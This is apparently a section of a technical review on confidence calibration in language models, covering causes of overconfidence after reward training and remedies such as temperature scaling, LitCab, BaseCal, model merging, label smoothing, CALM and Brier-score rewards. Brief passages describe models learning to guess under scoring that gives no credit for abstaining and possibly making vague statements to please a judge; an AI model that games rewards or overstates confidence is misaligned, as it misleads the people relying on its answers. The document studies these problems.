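Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions without guessing. On the other 400, the first model responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 40 right. The leaderboard scores the first at 60% and the second at 64%, although the second also gave 360 wrong answers. A developer who wants the higher score will prefer the second model, and one who uses the same scoring as a training reward will teach the model to guess.

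The lack of credit for abstaining explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't by itself explain overconfidence, because a model could guess and add that it is only 10% sure. It also can't directly explain GPT-4's results, because the charts compare probabilities for four letters and "I don't know" was not among them. The incentive to guess probably does the most harm when the reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, because the model then learns to answer everything and isn't rewarded for saying which answers are guesses.

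### Reasoning models that seem to stay calibrated

Some reasoning models don't fit these explanations well. In Müller and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's R1 models and Qwen3 gave answer-letter probabilities that were about as well calibrated as those of base models.

The DeepSeek models are weaker counterexamples than they look, because their last training step was supervised fine-tuning on the larger R1's reasoning, not reward training. The Qwen3 models are better counterexamples, because their last step was reward training, according to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026).

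Yet Qwen3 was clearly overconfident in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the model reason first. So the calibration that Müller and colleagues saw may come from the reasoning written just before the answer.

The two measurements also concern different probabilities. The formula applies to an answer's total probability over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it, which answer agreement estimates. A letter probability read at the end of one line of reasoning could be well calibrated even if the total is not. Using agreement, Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models with reasoning were overconfident on hard maths but underconfident on easy maths, whereas a model at the formula's end point would seldom be underconfident.

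OpenAI's reasoning models show how much calibration can vary among models with reward training. Scale AI compared their calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam with the errors they would have had if every answer had received a random confidence between 0 and 100:

| Model | Error with the model's own confidence | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (high) | 80 | 42 |
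| o4-mini (high) | 57 | 39 |
| o3 (high) | 34 | 36 |

The error for o3 is less than half that for o1, so reward training doesn't always lead to extreme overconfidence on this test. But o3 was not significantly better than random numbers. These figures show that the four models were overconfident to different degrees, not that any of them was well calibrated.

### How to tell the causes apart

Several of these causes may operate at once, and researchers can't tell how much each contributes by studying only finished models. They would need to start from one base model, keep the questions and the amount of training the same, and change one possible cause in each run.

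| Proposed cause | What to change | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening by any reward | The penalty strength *b* | A weaker penalty raises answer agreement, even on questions where accuracy stays the same |
| Biased reward model | Remove confidence statements before the reward model scores the reply | Stated confidence rises less, while answer agreement rises as before |
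| Preference collapse | Train only on matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better | Confidence rises on factual questions too |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Replace the reward model with an automatic checker | Overconfidence appears without any reward model |
| No credit for "I don't know" | Give partial credit for abstaining | The model guesses less, and its average confidence moves closer to its accuracy |

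Each run needs at least two confidence scores, because the causes make different predictions for stated confidence and answer agreement.

*Know When You're Wrong* comes closest to such an experiment. It compares three versions of Qwen3 4B Instruct trained on the same data from seven benchmarks, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO, and one with GRPO, a form of reward training that compares several answers to the same question. The supervised version had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reward training narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy, without correcting the underlying miscalibration.

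Using identical data removes the main weakness of the Mistral comparison and strengthens the case that the training objective matters. But the starting model had already been through reward training, so the experiment gives more direct evidence that supervised fine-tuning can correct overconfidence than of how a calibrated model becomes overconfident. The training data also included examples of the model judging answers, which gave the supervised version direct practice at estimating correctness. Repeating the comparison from a base model, without those examples, would test the effect of the objective alone.

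## Keeping or restoring calibration when fine-tuning

The ways a developer can correct a model's confidence depend on how much access they have to the model. A developer who sees only its text output can grade a few hundred answers and replace each stated confidence or agreement score with the accuracy observed at that score. Presenting the answer as the user's before asking about it also tends to reduce an assistant's overconfidence. Neither method helps much if the model states 95% confidence in nearly every answer. Developers with access to token probabilities, hidden states, the base model or the training process have other options.

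### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling works on logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. It divides every logit $z_i$ by the same positive number $\tau$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A $\tau$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a $\tau$ below 1 sharpens them. For example, if four options have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, setting $\tau$ = 2 lowers the top one to 0.64. The developer tries different values on labeled examples and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

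The most likely option stays the most likely, so accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't change. But the ranking of questions by confidence can change. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 0.60 on one question, with the rest spread evenly over three others, and splits its probability 0.55 to 0.45 between two options on another question. At $\tau$ = 2, the 0.60 falls to 0.41 and the 0.55 only to 0.53, so the order reverses.

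Temperature scaling is hard to beat when suitable marked answers are available. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with temperature scaling on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five question sets. Temperature scaling cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.09.

It often fails on questions of another kind, because the right temperature depends on how overconfident the model is there. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four assistants on multiple-choice questions. They fitted the temperature either on Alpaca's general instructions or on similar multiple-choice questions (with a slightly different test set). These are the ECEs:

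| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

For Llama and Vicuna, the temperature from Alpaca was worse than no correction at all.

Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling made calibration worse on paragraph-length answers, raising ECE from 0.169 to 0.246 on biographies written by Llama 2 7B. The task has no reference answers, so they fitted the temperature only on correct claims that the model itself had written. The model already gave the words in those claims high probability, so sharpening its probabilities lowered the loss further, and there were no false claims to penalise high confidence. A developer can avoid this by fitting the correction on both true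 and false claims, treating the confidence score as a prediction of whether each claim is true.

### LitCab: a small layer on the hidden states

LitCab, the method for which Liu and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper, adds one linear layer to an open-weight model. For each token, the layer takes the model's final hidden state $h_t$ and adjusts the logits:

$$z'_t = z_t + W h_t + b$$

Training changes only $W$ and $b$, which together add less than 2% to the model's parameters. The original model still generates the answers, and LitCab only rescores them.

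The training examples pair a correct answer $y$ with several wrong ones $y'$. With $\hat{p}$ for the adjusted length-normalised probability, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{y'} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + \hat{p}(y') - \hat{p}(y)\bigr).$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the correct answer and a wrong one. If the correct answer has 0.6 and the wrong one 0.5, the loss is 0.9. With 0.8 and 0.3, it falls to 0.5. If the layer gives both answers the same score, the loss is 1, whether that score is 0.2 or 0.9. This is therefore a ranking loss, and it doesn't directly favour 70% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. The starting point and early stopping probably matter a good deal. Liu and colleagues initially set the layer's weights to zero to keep it from changing the original scores too much.

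On Llama 2 7B, LitCab reduced the average ECE over the eight CaT tasks from 0.137 to 0.093. More than half of that reduction came from the lists in QAMPARI, where ECE fell from 0.290 to 0.096. Without QAMPARI, the average fell from 0.115 to 0.093. LitCab hardly changed ECE on biographies (0.169 to 0.166).

Surprisingly, the ranking loss barely improved ranking by one measure. The more confident half of the answers was 46.1% correct on average, compared with 45.9% before. The share of answers a system could keep while meeting a target accuracy rose on some tasks, for example from 11% to 20% on TriviaQA with a target of 60%. The training examples came from the same tasks as the test questions, so these results don't show how well the layer transfers to other tasks.

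### Scoring the answer with the base model

Tan and colleagues make use of the base model's better calibration in two ways, neither of which needs marked answers.

In BaseCal-ReEval, the tuned model writes the answer, and the base model is then run over the question and answer. The confidence score is the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens. BaseCal-Proj avoids this extra run by training a linear map from the tuned model's final hidden states to those of the base model. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped states into probabilities.

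Across the 15 combinations of model and question set, average ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.164 with BaseCal-ReEval and 0.186 with BaseCal-Proj. The improvement varied widely. For Llama 3.1 8B, BaseCal-ReEval lowered ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.453 to 0.246 on NaturalQuestions. Part of the remaining error may come from using an ordinary average of the token probabilities. In the earlier example of a 3-token answer with one doubtful token at 0.10 and the others at 0.95, the ordinary average is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.45.

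Tan and colleagues emphasise that BaseCal's linear map transfers well. For Llama 3.1 8B, average ECE stayed about the same when the map was trained on one question set and tested on another, while temperature scaling's rose by 0.089. But temperature scaling started from a much lower error. If the averages cover the same test sets, a temperature fitted on a different set still gave an ECE of roughly 0.15 to 0.18, compared with about 0.20 for the map. The better reason to use BaseCal is not having the marked answers that temperature scaling needs.

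BaseCal's tests cover short factual answers and multiple choice, not long reasoning. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had base models score the answers of five Qwen3 models on trivia, science and mathematics. These scores did worse than answer agreement for every model and dataset. Tan and colleagues found BaseCal better than a sampling method, but that method was a rescaled entropy, which doesn't estimate the chance that an answer is right. Their result is therefore little evidence of how BaseCal compares with agreement.

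### Merging the two models

A developer who has both sets of parameters can also blend them. With a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the simplest version is

$$\theta = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

Merging needs no training and no marked answers. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier tried it on Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They mostly interpolated along an arc instead of a straight line, which gives similar results. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count. ToxiGen tests for toxic language, and a higher score means safer output.

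| Weight on the tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An even blend halved the tuned model's ECE and was more accurate than either parent, but it lost much of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions and nearly all of its safety gain. A weight of 0.9 kept the instruction-following, but the safety score still dropped by 28 points. The paper points out that no merged model is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download, but this does little to reassure a company that wants to offer the merged model to customers.

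The loss in performance from merging varies by model family. For Llama 3.1 8B, merging with a coefficient of 0.9 lowered ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.191 to 0.064, but it also lowered the IFEval instruction-following score from 73% to 39%. For most assistants, merging seems to harm other abilities too much to be a good way to fix confidence.

### Label smoothing and its opposite results

Label smoothing changes the target of supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary training counts the reference token as 100% correct. Smoothing gives it $1 - \beta$ and spreads $\beta$ evenly over the whole vocabulary. If $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_k$ is the model's probability for token $k$, the loss for one token becomes

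$$L = -(1-\beta)\,\ln p_{\text{ref}} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k.$$

With $\beta$ = 0.1, a model that has memorised the training text gets its lowest loss when it gives the reference token a probability of about 0.90, not 1. This limits how much confidence grows over repeated passes. The same limit applies to tokens that the context makes almost certain, so smoothing can also cause underconfidence.

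Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three base models on each of three large instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at 0.1. These are the ECEs on MMLU:

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

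ECE fell in all nine cases, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most.

Liu and colleagues got the opposite result on SciQ, where ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.391. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with the same amount of smoothing, but on only about 2,000 examples and for ten passes. Accuracy on the more confident half of its SciQ answers fell from 76.4% to 21.2%. If the other half was no better, the model was right at most 21% of the time, and with an ECE of 0.391, its average confidence was probably no higher than about 60%. That confidence would have been reasonable for the original model. The ECE rose because fine-tuning had greatly reduced the model's accuracy, which label smoothing can't prevent.

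Liu and colleagues also suspect overfitting to a small dataset. They don't report a run with the same settings but without smoothing, so we can't tell from their result whether smoothing helped or hurt. Huang, Lu and Zeng did make that comparison, which is a good reason to trust their result more.

However, their tests were all multiple-choice. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four assistants with label smoothing on PopQA's short factual questions and tested them on free-text answers to TriviaQA. ECE, measured by answer agreement, ranged from 0.30 to 1.0. Vicuna's ECE of 1.0 means it was fully confident and wrong every time, presumably because it kept producing the same useless output. Anyone who tries label smoothing should therefore check free-text answers as well as option letters.

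Smoothing also helped less in Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters than in the one with 8 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a network with few features and a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability very far, so there is less overconfidence to remove. Gemma 2 2B is an exception, since it has a very large vocabulary but gained the most. They attribute this to Gemma's cap on the size of its logits, but a cap should itself make extreme confidence harder to reach.

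### Putting calibration into the training objective

Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains a model for correct answers and calibration together. Xiao and colleagues proposed it in 2025, in the paper where they attributed poor calibration to preference collapse. Their charts show that it improved calibration, but it did badly when Jin and colleagues used it as a baseline. After training on Alpaca, the method lowered ECE on multiple-choice questions in two of four models but tripled it in Vicuna, from 0.058 to 0.175. After training on similar multiple-choice questions, it raised Vicuna's accuracy by 12 points and Mistral's by 7, but ECE was about 0.24 in all four models. Researchers seldom get the best out of a rival method, but Jin and colleagues did tune its settings for the free-text test, where it still did worse than no correction.

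Their own method, CALM, builds an adjustable version of temperature scaling into fine-tuning. Every token in the vocabulary gets its own temperature and its own shift up or down, written together as $\alpha$. Training then has two levels:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; H\bigl(\alpha, \theta(\alpha)\bigr) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta; \alpha).$$

The inner level fits the model's parameters $\theta$ to the training answers. The outer level chooses the adjustments that maximize the entropy $H$, or spread, of the predictions on held-out questions. Solving this exactly would take far too much computation for a language model, so CALM approximates the inner solution with a few ordinary training steps.

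When trained on Alpaca, CALM lowered multiple-choice ECE in all four models. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy also fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Llama's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.105, but its average on five general language tests dropped by almost 6 points. A simple penalty for low entropy, without the two levels, gave a higher ECE in every model. When trained on PopQA and tested on free-text answers to TriviaQA, CALM had an average ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the original assistants.

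CALM looks most useful when the questions will differ from the training data. When they were similar, temperature scaling was better in all four models, by 0.022 to 0.175 for Llama, and took much less computation. CALM's outer level also always pushes the model towards lower confidence, without checking whether it is overconfident, so it would make an underconfident model worse calibrated.

### Rewards built on the Brier score

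Because a right-or-wrong reward ignores stated confidence, Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 to subtract the squared error of that confidence. With $C$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = C - (q - C)^2.$$

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

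The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true chance gives the highest average reward. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, stating 50% gives 0.45, and stating 99% gives 0.41.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question with nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, this strategy scores 0, and the best attainable reward is $p^2$, which rises with the chance of being right.

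This reward corrects the model's stated confidence but not how often its sampled answers agree. In the two-answer example from the discussion of reward training, the answers have chances of 0.70 and 0.30 of being correct. If the model states those chances as its confidence, the answers earn 0.49 and 0.09 on average. The difference is 0.40, the same as under a right-or-wrong reward, so training with the same penalty strength would also push the leading answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.992. A developer should therefore judge how likely an answer is to be correct by the model's stated confidence, not by how often the model repeats it.

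The calculation also assumes that answers are marked correctly. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the best policy is to state the chance that the checker accepts the answer, which is 73% for an answer that is right 70% of the time.

### A confidence score for each statement

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model to add a numerical confidence after every statement as it writes a long answer. On three sets of long-answer questions, LoVeC was better calibrated than methods that compare repeated samples, and 20 times faster. They also report that the method carries over well to other subjects.

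This kind of training requires judging whether each statement is true, so the judge's errors affect the confidence scores. If the reward is also higher for true statements, it may encourage the model to make vague ones.

### What trained confidence learns to track

Several of these remedies train a score on graded answers and then rely on it elsewhere. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what such a score picks up. They trained each of ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the correct option. For this they used a small set of added weights and a linear layer on the final hidden state. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics didn't appear in training.

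The predictions worked well by the usual standard. Their correlation with accuracy on the test topics averaged 0.73, while the untrained models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04. (Some of that gap may come from using a linear layer instead of words.)

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with output consistency, a measure of how concentrated a model's answers are:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

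Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over $M$ options. Suppose a model gives one of four options 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the 0.97 option is correct and 0.01 otherwise.

In Qwen3.5 9B, the trained confidence on medical questions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems were very similar to the training problems, while the medical test topics were new.

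Other comparisons support this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy better than consistency on arithmetic questions, but not on science or medicine questions. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely predictions tracked consistency and the less closely they tracked accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

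Far from its training data, a trained confidence score thus seems mostly to predict how much the model's sampled answers would agree. That's still useful, since it saves drawing the samples. But, like agreement, it will miss mistakes that the model repeats every time. The experiment covers small models on multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so LoVeC's transfer on long text may work differently. LoVeC would be worth testing on false claims that a model repeats in every sample.

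### A procedure for someone about to fine-tune

1. Save the starting model, and the base model if it's available. Set aside about 1,000 marked questions like those that users will ask, a second set unlike the tuning data, and a few hundred more for fitting corrections. Measure accuracy, ECE and AUROC on both test sets before training.
2. For supervised fine-tuning, begin with LoRA and a single pass. If the dataset has tens of thousands of examples, repeat the run with label smoothing at 0.1, and keep the smoothed version only if its free-text answers are as accurate. With a few thousand examples, it's safer to leave smoothing out.
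3. For reward training on problems with checkable answers, have the model state its confidence and use the reward with both correctness and the Brier score. For paragraphs, ask for a confidence after each statement, and have people check some of the judge's verdicts.
4. After training, look at accuracy first. If it has dropped, go back to an earlier copy or change the data or settings, because correcting the confidence scores won't bring the lost knowledge back.
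5. If ECE has risen and AUROC is still good, fit a temperature on the spare marked questions. Check it on the second test set too. If there are no marked answers to fit it on, let the base model score short factual answers, but don't rely on this for long reasoning.
6. If AUROC is close to 0.5, rescaling can't help. Use answer agreement if the extra samples are affordable. Otherwise train a small layer on marked answers from every subject in which people will use the model.
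7. Consider merging only if there is time to repeat the safety and instruction-following tests. Start with a weight of about 0.9 on the tuned model.
8. Test again whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes. Until there are marked answers for a new subject, have a person check even the confident answers.
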